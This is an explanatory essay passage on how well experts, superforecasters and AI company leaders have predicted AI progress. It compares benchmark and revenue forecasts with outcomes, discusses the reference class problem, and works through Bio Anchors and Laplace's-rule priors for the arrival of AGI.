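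The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. Some respondents focused on how hard the problems were and didn't look at how quickly scores had been rising. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance to OpenAI raising its rating of the danger of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse from medium to high, but OpenAI did raise it.

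People who expected AGI-like machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. Their predictions were very slightly less accurate, though the difference could be chance. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise fast and still think AGI is far off if they doubt that the benchmarks measure what AGI requires.

### The LEAP panel

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Every month it surveys 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert expected AI to score 75% on the FrontierMath benchmark by 2030, and the median member of the public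 expected 50%. AI passed both figures within about a year of the survey.

Forecasts for programming went out of date even faster. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel predicted scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that this meant solving five problems out of fifteen, and that four earlier models had solved three different ones between them. The jump was therefore less dramatic than it looks in percentages, but AI still reached the experts' 2030 figure about five years early.

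In April 2026 the panel was asked to forecast METR's time horizon, which measures the length of software tasks, in hours of a human expert's work, that AI can complete at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, the best model could then handle tasks of 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Most of the progress that both groups had expected by December had occurred within three weeks.

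In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050, and the superforecasters' is 2047. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outdo nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel underestimated the speed of progress on FrontierMath, which weakens any argument for 2050 that rests on how hard mathematics and programming are for AI, though it doesn't prove that 2050 is too late.

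Survey questions can also mislead readers of the results. *Introducing LEAP*, the project's launch post, first gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader objected that the panel had predicted what share of its members would choose the rapid scenario as the best fit in 2030, not how likely rapid progress was. The institute corrected the wording.

### Todd's review of who was too slow

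Benjamin Todd argued in a March 2025 article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of falling for company hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he checks that criticism by comparing several groups' forecasts with 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that when they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months.

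His own forecasts were too low as well. When he joined LEAP in August 2025, he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, well above the institute's 33%. But his forecast of a six-hour METR time horizon by the end of 2026 still looked about right in October.

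Todd gives two reasons for his misses. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often forecast a result halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. He had also misread how scores grow in the early stages. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, but Todd had been thinking of it as a rise to 12%.

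Progress in mathematics surprised him most, as it did almost everyone else. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median answer was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved the problem, though formal validation could take several years. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

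Todd had given a 7% chance of a Millennium Prize solution by December 2027. He had thought AI might find it much harder to come up with a new idea than to solve a difficult problem whose answer someone already knew. Todd says few people saw the progress coming, but Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted it in July 2025. Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

The review has some weaknesses. Todd has publicly argued for early AGI, so the result supports his view, although he reports his own errors in detail. Eighteen months is also a short test period, and one unexpectedly strong trend can make everyone who forecast otherwise look bad on many questions at once. The ranking of superforecasters below experts isn't completely stable. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than experts expected.

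Even so, the results are some evidence against Marcus's general advice. Moving the LEAP panel's dates for FrontierMath later to allow for AI's history of delays would have made them less accurate.

### What company leaders promised

Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and other company leaders have made dated predictions that anyone can check. In March 2025, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest (Intelligibberish, *The Prediction Reckoning*, 2026). Anthropic later said in a securities filing that its model Claude had produced over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026).

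That was 18 months after Amodei spoke, so the prediction took at most three times as long as his longer deadline to come true at Anthropic, and Claude could have passed 90% in an earlier month. But Amodei had spoken of code in general, and Anthropic's figure is weak evidence about programmers elsewhere, because the company makes Claude and has every reason to use it heavily. If the prediction is read as covering all code, Amodei missed his deadline, and it isn't clear by how much.

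Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, missed by more. Asked in May 2024 how long AGI would take, he replied "Next year." That December he wrote that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, and perhaps of all humans by 2027 or 2028. He put the chance that AI would surpass all humans by 2030 at about 100%. The 2025 date passed without AGI, and in spring 2026 LEAP's experts still thought it was decades away.

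OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (September 2026) said it had met this goal on time, but it was judging its own work, and "intern" is open to interpretation. According to *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026), in October OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. They succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs but only 25% when writing the code that serves models to users.

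Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was close on a much harder question. At the beginning of 2025 he said that his company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium Prize Problem, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Press reports suggested that he meant Navier–Stokes. OpenAI, rather than Google DeepMind, announced the solution about two months after that period ended.

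The deadlines for other forecasts haven't passed yet. In January 2025 Amodei predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. *Introducing LEAP* quotes both. All of these are well-known statements rather than a representative sample, so they can't show how often company leaders are right.

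### Errors by subject

Forecasters have had the most data on benchmark scores, and they have often failed to use it. In the persuasion tournament, individual superforecasters and experts did no better over all 38 questions than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned things that change slowly or rare events that didn't happen, and simple rules predict both well. For AI benchmarks, the forecasters who did well in 2025 were those who expected fast progress to continue. Overestimates, such as those for SWE-bench, have been smaller and less common than underestimates.

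Some people object that companies train their models to do well on benchmarks, so a rising score needn't mean a more useful product. Revenue is a partial check on this, because customers have to pay. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue (what they would earn in a year at their current rate) of $16 billion by the end of the year. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

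Part of that error came from the survey itself, which gave $4.7 billion as the starting point when the real figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. According to Epoch AI's analysis, many respondents seemed to assume that revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low because revenue grew almost fivefold.

The following year's forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that they had reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress overall than has occurred, but it had its leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of the year may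 be too high.

Forecasts of scientific results had the largest errors, measured in years. These results are difficult to forecast by extending a trend because a famous problem has no score that rises from 10% to 20% and then to 40%, as a benchmark can, before it is solved. In LEAP's second survey, in August and September 2025, the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave about a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. The median expert gave a 60% chance of this happening by 2040.

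The question's rules lowered those numbers. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, noticed that a solution would count only once the Clay Mathematics Institute accepted it, at least two years after publication. He told the Forecasting Research Institute that he had therefore put only 2% on 2027, but 40% on 2030 and 80% on 2040. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution can't count until September 2028 at the earliest, so Mayland's 2% should score very well, even though the solution appeared more than a year before the 2027 deadline. Anyone who grades AI forecasts needs to know whether the question was about an event or about an institution recognising it.

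Products and services have a more uneven record. The researchers in Grace's 2016 survey expected AI to handle telephone banking as well as a person by 2022 and to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about the same time. When Alexander graded the survey, AI had done neither. These tasks are more like Marcus's examples of Duplex and the driverless car than benchmarks are, because a working service also has to handle difficult customers or shirts that are hard to fold. In August 2026 Altman conceded that AI would take longer to become mainstream than he and other enthusiasts had expected. Changing how people behave "is much harder than the tech nerds realize," he said (Wright 2026, *Sam Altman Admits It's Going to Take a Long Time*).

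Measured use of AI at work has run slightly ahead of forecasts. Most of the forecasters Todd reviewed expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks in the United States by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. The LEAP panel's forecasts for driverless taxis will be a better test of predictions about physical products. Its experts expected these taxis to provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from 0.27% at the end of 2024. Mayland expected only 2.2%, because companies have to build the cars and comply with each city's regulations.

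Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and Todd finds that they were right. They had some reason to be confident, since national economies rarely change much in a year or two. AI Digest's readers expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Amodei forecast a larger economic effect in May 2025, when he said that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, a period that ends in May 2030.

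## Which past forecasts to count and what a miss shows

The superforecasters' errors on mathematics are a reason to expect AGI sooner, and Musk's missed date is a reason to expect it later. Both are part of the history of AI forecasting, so the date someone in 2026 predicts for AGI could depend heavily on which past forecasts they include in the reference class.

### One event, many base rates

The problem of choosing which cases to count is much older than AI. The Victorian logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people and helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. An English person with tuberculosis belongs to both groups, so a doctor could cite a 90% chance that moving there would help or a 90% chance that it would harm. Figures for English people with tuberculosis would help, but perhaps only three of them have ever gone, which is too few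 to give a reliable rate.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, describes the general problem. People can classify an event in several ways, and its probability can change with the classification. Philosophers had mostly treated this as a flaw in frequentism, the theory that a probability is a frequency within some class. Hájek argues that the rival theories have the same problem unless they are too vague to guide decisions. He suggests treating every probability as conditional. For example, a trip may have one chance of helping a traveller given that the traveller is English and another given that the traveller has tuberculosis, and both figures can be correct. This removes the contradiction, but Hájek accepts that the traveller still has to decide which figure to act on.

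According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), statistical methods can greatly reduce the reference class problem across a large set of predictions, though they can't solve it for any single one. Forecasters of benchmark scores are getting closer to having such a set, with dozens of questions already settled, but the arrival of AGI is a single case.

A forecaster of AGI has at least five classes to choose from:

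| Past forecasts | How they turned out | Effect on an AGI date |
|---|---|---|
| Published dates for AGI | Every date that has passed was too early | Later, or only less certain |
| Companies' dates for their own products | Often late, by very different amounts | Later |
| Extrapolations of measured AI trends | Mostly too slow since 2021 | Earlier |
| The forecaster's own predictions | Depends on the person | Either way |
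| Forecasts about technology in general | Errors in both directions | Less certain |

The extrapolations are the closest match to *AI 2027*, which relied heavily on measured trends. But most of the successful ones predicted a test score a year or so ahead. Forecasting AGI from a trend also requires estimating how far the trend must run before AGI exists, and people have done much worse at that. In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted that by 2010 supercomputers would perform 10 trillion operations per second, his estimate for the human brain. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but AGI didn't follow.

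The measurements behind a forecast can also be wrong. A commenter on *Predictable updating about AI risk* recalls that, from about 2018 to 2021, some people argued that progress would stall unless AGI came before 2025. OpenAI had reported that the computing power used to train the largest AI models was doubling every 3.4 months, and at that rate a single training run would cost around a trillion dollars by 2025. The real doubling time was probably six to ten months, which left much more room for growth.

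A forecaster's own record is usually the smallest class of past forecasts to count. Todd's recent forecasts were mostly too slow, which is a reason to move his next ones earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, wrote as a teenager in 1999 that the most realistic date for an AI to improve itself beyond human control was 2020. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He says he has since changed his methods. If so, his old errors are weak evidence about his current forecasts, but any forecaster can claim this, and it takes years to find out whether the new methods are better.

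Technology in general provides many more cases, but they have less in common with AGI. Some people predicted powered flight decades too early, while others said it was fifty years away just two years before it happened. The superforecasters who were too cautious about AI were too optimistic about green hydrogen. Averaging over such cases gives a wide range of dates and little reason to move a forecast earlier or later.

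Ideally the class would contain forecasts of AGI that people based on measured trends, at a time when AI could already do a day's programming. A few such forecasts exist and might settle the question, but none has come due. This is Venn's problem again, since only the broader classes have plenty of completed cases, and they support different conclusions.

### What an unbroken run of misses shows

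Every published date for AGI that has passed was wrong, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the next one will be wrong too. Until AGI arrives, every date that has passed will have been wrong, whether AGI is a month or fifty years away. Similarly, every date forecast for powered flight that had passed by 1902 was wrong, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

An unbroken run of missed forecasts is certain whether AGI is near or far, so it can't help anyone tell which is true. The long wait for AGI is separate evidence, which Laplace's rule can turn into a probability that AGI will arrive in the next year.

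Alexander makes a similar argument about warnings in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (2024). A doctor tells a patient not to take 100 mg of an experimental drug, because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it anyway and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Each warning was reasonable, because every drug is toxic at some dose and the danger rises with the dose.

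The comparison works for someone who says that AGI might come this decade, but not for someone who says that it will. I. J. Good named 1978, which was a mistake in a way that the doctor's advice was not. The argument also assumes that AGI will come eventually. Most people in this dispute accept that, but someone who thinks AGI may be impossible can treat the long wait as evidence for their view.

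Alexander also shows how much trust a failed forecaster should lose. He compares a theory that gives a 2% chance of disaster each time with one that gives no chance. If the two start out equally likely, the first still has a 48.5% chance of being right after three occasions without a disaster. A theory that gave a 90% chance each time would be almost ruled out.

The same arithmetic applies to AGI dates. Suppose one forecaster gives a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, a sceptic gives 2%, and an onlooker trusts them equally. If 2027 ends without AGI, the onlooker should still give the first forecaster a 42% chance of having had the better model. If the first forecaster had said 95%, that figure would be about 5%. Simon said without qualification that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, so he should lose a similarly large amount of trust. A forecaster who says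 2027 is the most likely year but puts most of the probability on later years should lose much less if 2027 passes without AGI.

How much weight to give someone's claim that AGI is coming "soon" depends on how often people say so when it is true and how often they say so when it is false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI within ten years, or odds of 1 to 9, and then hears an AI researcher say it is coming soon. If researchers say this twice as often when AGI is within ten years as when it isn't, the odds double to 2 to 9, or about 18%. If they say it equally often either way, the chance stays at 10%.

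Even in the second case, the researcher's statement doesn't lower the chance below 10%. It would do that only if people said "soon" less often when AGI was near. A history of false alarms can therefore be a good reason to ignore a new alarm, but not to expect AGI later than one did before hearing it. Since the missed dates can't justify Marcus's "years if not decades", that estimate has to rest mainly on what he thinks of current AI.

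The older record looks like the case in which "soon" carries no information. If forecasters had been tracking a fixed date, their predicted waits would have shortened over the years. AI Impacts found a correlation of 0.13 between the year of a prediction and the predicted wait, so if anything the waits grew slightly, although most of the predictions were made within a decade or two of each other. The similarity between forecasts from before and after 2000 suggests the same thing.

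Forecasters can keep predicting the same wait without making an error in reasoning. Someone who gives AGI a 2.3% chance of arriving in any year has a median wait of about thirty years. If ten years pass and they still think 2.3% is right, their median wait is still about thirty years. AI Impacts therefore treats the constant waits as only modest evidence of inaccuracy. But a forecast that would be the same in any decade, however reasonable, doesn't help anyone judge whether AGI is closer now than it was before.

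Past forecasts provide only half of the comparison. Many forecasters said "soon" when AGI was far away, but nobody has yet observed what forecasters say when it is near. The false alarms still limit how much one forecast of "soon" can count as evidence. Suppose a third of forecasters said "soon" in the decades when it was false. Even if every forecaster says "soon" when it is true, they would say it only three times as often as when it is false. One such forecast would then raise the odds in the example from 1:9 (10%) to at most 3:9 (25%). Agreement among many forecasters could count for more, but only if they reached their views separately.

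Researchers have recently started to give earlier dates. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The equivalent date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 38 and then to 24. However, the date for machines that could take over every occupation was 2116.

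The predicted wait fell by fourteen years between one survey and the next, which is very different from the old pattern. This suggests that researchers were reacting to something, possibly ChatGPT, which had come out between the two surveys. They may have learned that AGI was closer, or been carried along by the excitement, as some of the field's founders seem to have been in the 1960s. A prediction that AGI will come soon is consistent with either explanation, so a forecaster would learn more by asking what the researchers saw that changed their minds, and whether anyone could have seen it in 1965.

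### Who publishes a date

People who publish dates for AGI are an unrepresentative sample of people with opinions about it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* lists five reasons why early dates are published more often than late ones. One is that people are keen to announce surprising views. Another is that an author describing life in 2050 will mention human-level AI if they expect it by then, but will leave it out if they expect it later, so nobody will record their forecast. AI Impacts thinks these effects make the median published date earlier by less than a decade and are much weaker in surveys.

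Career choice may matter more, since people who are hopeful about AI are more likely to work on it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that this makes the recorded predictions too early by on the order of decades, because AI and AGI researchers made so many of them. Surveys of researchers don't remove this bias, since they go to the same hopeful people.

Critics of AI forecasting seldom mention a 1960 forecast by the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, which is far less quotable than Simon's prediction that year about machines doing any human work. In a widely read paper about people and computers working together, Licklider reported that an Air Force study group expected it to be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking of military value. He thought that would leave perhaps fifteen years for the partnership, though it "may be 10 or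 500". Muehlhauser found the passage by reading the original sources.

Selection makes the old failures reflect less badly on the field, because they were largely the failures of its optimists. It also makes today's early dates weaker evidence. If some people always expect AGI within ten years and always publish, readers will find such forecasts in any decade, whether or not AGI is near. Neither the old list nor a list of this year's interviews can therefore be treated as the considered opinion of AI researchers.

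### Kokotajlo on the misuse of the outside view

In his 2021 essay, Kokotajlo asked people to stop using the phrase "outside view". He had heard people describe one well-known model of AI timelines as both an outside view and an inside view. Researchers have evidence that reference classes improve forecasts, and his main worry is that people claim the same authority for a hunch that AGI sounds too much like science fiction by calling it an outside view.

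He makes the same complaint about correcting for bias, when someone notices that people tend to predict AGI too early, moves their own date later, and calls this the outside view. They choose the size of the correction by intuition and look for biases in only one direction, whereas the original method took the correction from data on similar cases. This is relevant to Marcus's charge because a forecaster who moved a date later because of past false alarms would also have to ask whether to move it earlier because of the superforecasters' errors on mathematics.

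The best reply comes from a reader who reviewed the essay and found it too absolute. The reviewer pointed out that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", yet nobody proposes giving those words up. Remembering to take the outside view had often led the reviewer to better predictions, and the reviewer would have advised people to say which method they mean and ask others to do the same. Kokotajlo called this "very sensible" but stood by his stronger version. Another reader still found the two labels useful, one for reasoning from patterns and the other for reasoning from mechanisms.

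The reviewer seems right about the words. A forecaster who knows that a group usually misses its dates has learned something, even without good data on by how much, and a rough correction may be better than none. But Kokotajlo's point about direction still holds. It is fairly safe to assume that a company's launch date is too early, because many such dates have passed and the products have arrived late. We have no comparable evidence for AGI dates, because a forecast that is too late can't be proved wrong until AGI exists.

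### Yudkowsky and the thirty-year forecast

Failed forecasts can also count against people who expect AGI late. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue with imagined opponents, Yudkowsky (2021) used them to attack a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, whose dates he thought were too late. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when someone could afford that much. People call her report Bio Anchors because she based the amounts on biological quantities such as the computing power of the brain. It gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, as Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors*.

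Yudkowsky places the report at the end of a series of failures that starts with Moravec. Ray Kurzweil then used a higher figure for the brain, and around 2006 someone else estimated that evolution had used about 10^43 operations to produce human brains. Both corrected the previous number but kept the method. Yudkowsky thinks the method can't work, because the computation an AGI needs depends on how much its builders know. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict AGI for the year in which engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

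He says old failures justify "defeasible skepticism, but not invincible skepticism" about a new forecast, and he holds them against Cotra only because he thinks she made the same mistake. This is a useful way to choose a reference class. A past failure counts against a new forecast to the extent that the same thing could go wrong again.

Yudkowsky also cites Platt's law, a half-joking rule named after the writer Charles Platt, that people always forecast AGI thirty years ahead. Cotra's median was about thirty years away when she wrote. Yudkowsky predicts that two years before AGI arrives, someone will publish another such estimate putting it thirty years off, and that it will be exactly as informative as hers. As with "soon", if people say "thirty years" whether AGI is near or far, the forecast is no evidence that AGI is far.

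Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He thought Platt's law fitted the data only loosely, and noted that his own median, after reading the report, was forty years away. He also thought Yudkowsky had misunderstood the purpose of the calculation. Cotra had calculated when people could afford to build transformative AI by one very wasteful route. A cheaper route would get them there sooner, so her date works better as a rough upper limit than as a precise guess.

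Karnofsky also questioned whether the earlier forecasts had failed badly. In 1988 most people thought human-level AI was nowhere close. Karnofsky took Moravec's forecast to be 2010 to 2020. If human-level AI arrives between 2025 and 2040, Moravec will have been much closer than most people were. By that standard, "a few decades away" has been a good answer for the last few decades, and putting a forecast in the same class as Moravec's does not discredit it.

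Moravec's forecast may still come true, though it is the best-known failure in Yudkowsky's series. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that Moravec had expected $10 million supercomputers to be powerful enough before 2010, but $1,000 personal computers only by 2030. Christiano read him as predicting large effects from AI between those dates. Kokotajlo checked the book and found a claim that machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty years, or by 2038. Anyone counting misses would have to decide what Moravec meant before scoring his forecast.

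Five years on, Bio Anchors looks wrong because it underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, a problem that neither side stressed. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander writes that most of Cotra's assumptions held up. Companies spent about as much on computing as she expected, and more computing did produce better AI. But she had assumed that improved algorithms would make each unit of computing about 30% more effective every year, and the true figure was closer to 200%. She had admitted that she had researched this part least.

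Together with some smaller errors, this meant that effective computing power, which takes better algorithms into account, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. A millionfold increase takes about eleven years at the slower rate and six at the faster one. When the analyst John Crox put the measured rates into an updated version of the model, its forecast date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Alexander calls Cotra's date twenty years too late. AGI hasn't arrived, so he is comparing her date with newer forecasts, and the LEAP panel's experts still had a median of 2050 this spring. Researchers have measured the error in the growth rate, though, so it doesn't depend on anyone's forecast.

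Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast leaned too late, but he was less successful in explaining why. He expected researchers to find a different way of building AI that would make her calculation irrelevant, and he suspected that larger versions of GPT-3 would stall not far beyond GPT-4's level. Later models went well past that, partly by using more computation on each answer. Alexander considers this too small a change to be the different approach Yudkowsky expected. Someone who dismissed Bio Anchors in the belief that biological forecasts always fail would have rejected a model that mainly needed one better number.

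### Learning from surprises

A forecaster who keeps predicting events later than they happen can conclude that the next forecast should be earlier. The forecaster can also conclude that every detailed model deserves less trust, including the ones that now point to AGI within a few years, and rely more on how long hard technical problems have usually taken. This second conclusion may well push the predicted date back.

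How a forecaster responds to a miss should depend on whether they know what went wrong. Todd found that he had misjudged how scores grow when they start near zero, and Crox identified the growth rate that Cotra had set too low. In such cases the forecaster can correct the error and use the method again. Moving the date even earlier because past forecasts were too slow would correct the same error twice. If nobody can explain the miss, the forecaster has more reason to doubt the whole approach.

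Someone who doubts a model need not expect AGI later than it predicts. Bio Anchors gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now favour. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, thought it overconfident because Cotra had used single values for quantities that nobody knew precisely. If she had spread her probabilities more widely around the same median, the chance of AGI by 2031 would have gone up. Alexander complains that many critics overlooked this. They noticed that the model might be wrong and concluded that there was nothing to worry about, without considering that its dates might be too late.

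For someone who expects AGI next year, the same doubt works mostly in the other direction, toward later dates, because AGI can come at most a year earlier than they expect but could come decades later. A forecaster might start with a median of 2028 and an 80% chance by 2035. If they begin to distrust the model, they might keep the median but lengthen the tail by lowering the 80% to 65%. Marcus could fairly ask the *AI 2027* team for this kind of correction.

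## Turning decades without human-level AI into a probability

Forecasters usually turn the long wait for AGI into a probability by starting from a rule by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. The same reasoning works for a run of failures. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2021) adapted the rule to AGI, which he defined as costing no more than a human doing the same work. He found that decades of failure should greatly lower the probability of AGI for anyone who had expected it to be easy, but barely change it for anyone who had expected it to be hard.

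### Laplace's rule

Suppose each year of AI research is one attempt at AGI, and every attempt has the same unknown chance of success, p. Laplace's rule starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For a given p, the chance that the first n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, and averaging this over all values of p gives 1/(n + 1). By the same formula, the chance that the first n + 1 attempts all fail is 1/(n + 2). Dividing 1/(n + 2) by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that the next attempt fails once n have failed, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that it succeeds is therefore 1/(n + 2).

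If AI research began with the Dartmouth conference in 1956, it had gone 64 years without producing AGI by the end of 2020. Laplace's rule then gives AGI a 1 in 66 chance of arriving in 2021, a 1 in 67 chance in 2022 if it doesn't arrive in 2021, and so on. To find the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, a forecaster first multiplies the sixteen yearly chances that it doesn't arrive: 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. This cancels to 65/81, or about 80%, so the chance of AGI is about 20%. Davidson writes in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter account of the work, that he chose 2036 for comparison with Karnofsky's 2016 estimate that transformative AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving within twenty years.

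The rule gives AGI too high a chance of arriving early. In 1956, with no failures yet, n is 0, so the rule implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within the first ten. In the comments on Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* (2021), Nuño Sempere pointed out that the Dartmouth organisers had been very optimistic. They thought that ten men could make a significant advance on at least one of the field's main problems in a summer. Davidson wasn't sure that even they would have given AGI a 50% chance within a year, and thought they would have been wrong to. He accepted their optimism as some reason to start with a higher chance than he otherwise would have.

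The length of an attempt also affects the answer. If each attempt lasts a month instead of a year, Laplace's rule gives AGI a 99% chance of arriving in the first ten years. With two-year attempts, the chance is 83%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, fixed this with a formula that doesn't depend on the length of an attempt. If something hasn't happened for T years, the chance that it won't happen in the next t years is 1/(1 + t/T). For AGI, with T at 64 and t at 16, that is 80%, the same as before. The choice between months and years has little effect after decades of failures. But the new formula gives AGI as high a chance as the old one did, and Sevilla and Erdil warn against relying on it when there was good reason from the start to expect a long wait.

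### Davidson's four inputs

Anyone in 1956 could have known that ambitious research rarely succeeds within a year. Laplace's rule leaves that knowledge out. Davidson put it back by letting the forecaster choose four inputs:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success in the first year of trying, before anyone has seen a failure. If it is 1/X, Laplace's rule sets X at 2.
- The number of virtual successes determines how fast failures lower that chance. The name comes from a way of reading Laplace's rule, as if the forecaster had seen one success and one failure before the first real attempt.
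- The start date determines which failures count.
- The definition of a trial can be a year, or a fixed percentage increase in research or computing power.

With v virtual successes, the chance of success after n failures is 1/(X + n/v). Suppose X is 100 and fifty years have passed without success. With one virtual success, the chance for the next year falls from 1/100 to 1/150. With a tenth of one it falls to 1/600, and with ten it falls only to 1/105. Davidson thought the drop to 1/600 was far too big, since fifty failures are unsurprising when each year has a 1 in 100 chance. He thought the drop to 1/105 was too small, and used one virtual success for most of his work.

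The chance of AGI in the next year is then 1/(X + n). Multiplying the yearly chances of failure, as before, gives the chance of AGI within m years:

1 − (X + n − 1)/(X + n + m − 1)

His preferred value for X was 300. With 64 years of failure and 16 years to go, the formula gives 1 − 363/379, or about 4%. Without the failures, it would give 1 − 299/315, or about 5%, so they lower the probability by less than one percentage point. If X is 50, they cut it by about half, from 25% to 12%.

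| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in 16 years, with no failures yet | Same chance after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 5% | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The failures matter more to an optimist because they are more surprising. Someone who started at 1/2 gave 64 failures in a row a 1.5% chance, while someone who started at 1/1,000 gave them a 94% chance and so learns almost nothing from them.

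Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence against its arriving soon. The failure gives good reason to distrust high estimates, because if each year since 1956 is one trial and the formula starts with one virtual success, no choice of X gives more than a 20% chance of AGI in the sixteen years to 2036. But he thinks it can't by itself justify an estimate below about 5%. A forecaster with a lower estimate must have thought before research began that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, or know something about AI that the formula leaves out.

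If 2026 ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failures, with ten years left until the end of 2036. With X at 300, the chance of AGI in those ten years is 1 − 369/379, or 2.6%. Almost all of the fall from 4% comes from the shorter period, since leaving out the six latest failures would raise the figure only to 2.7%.

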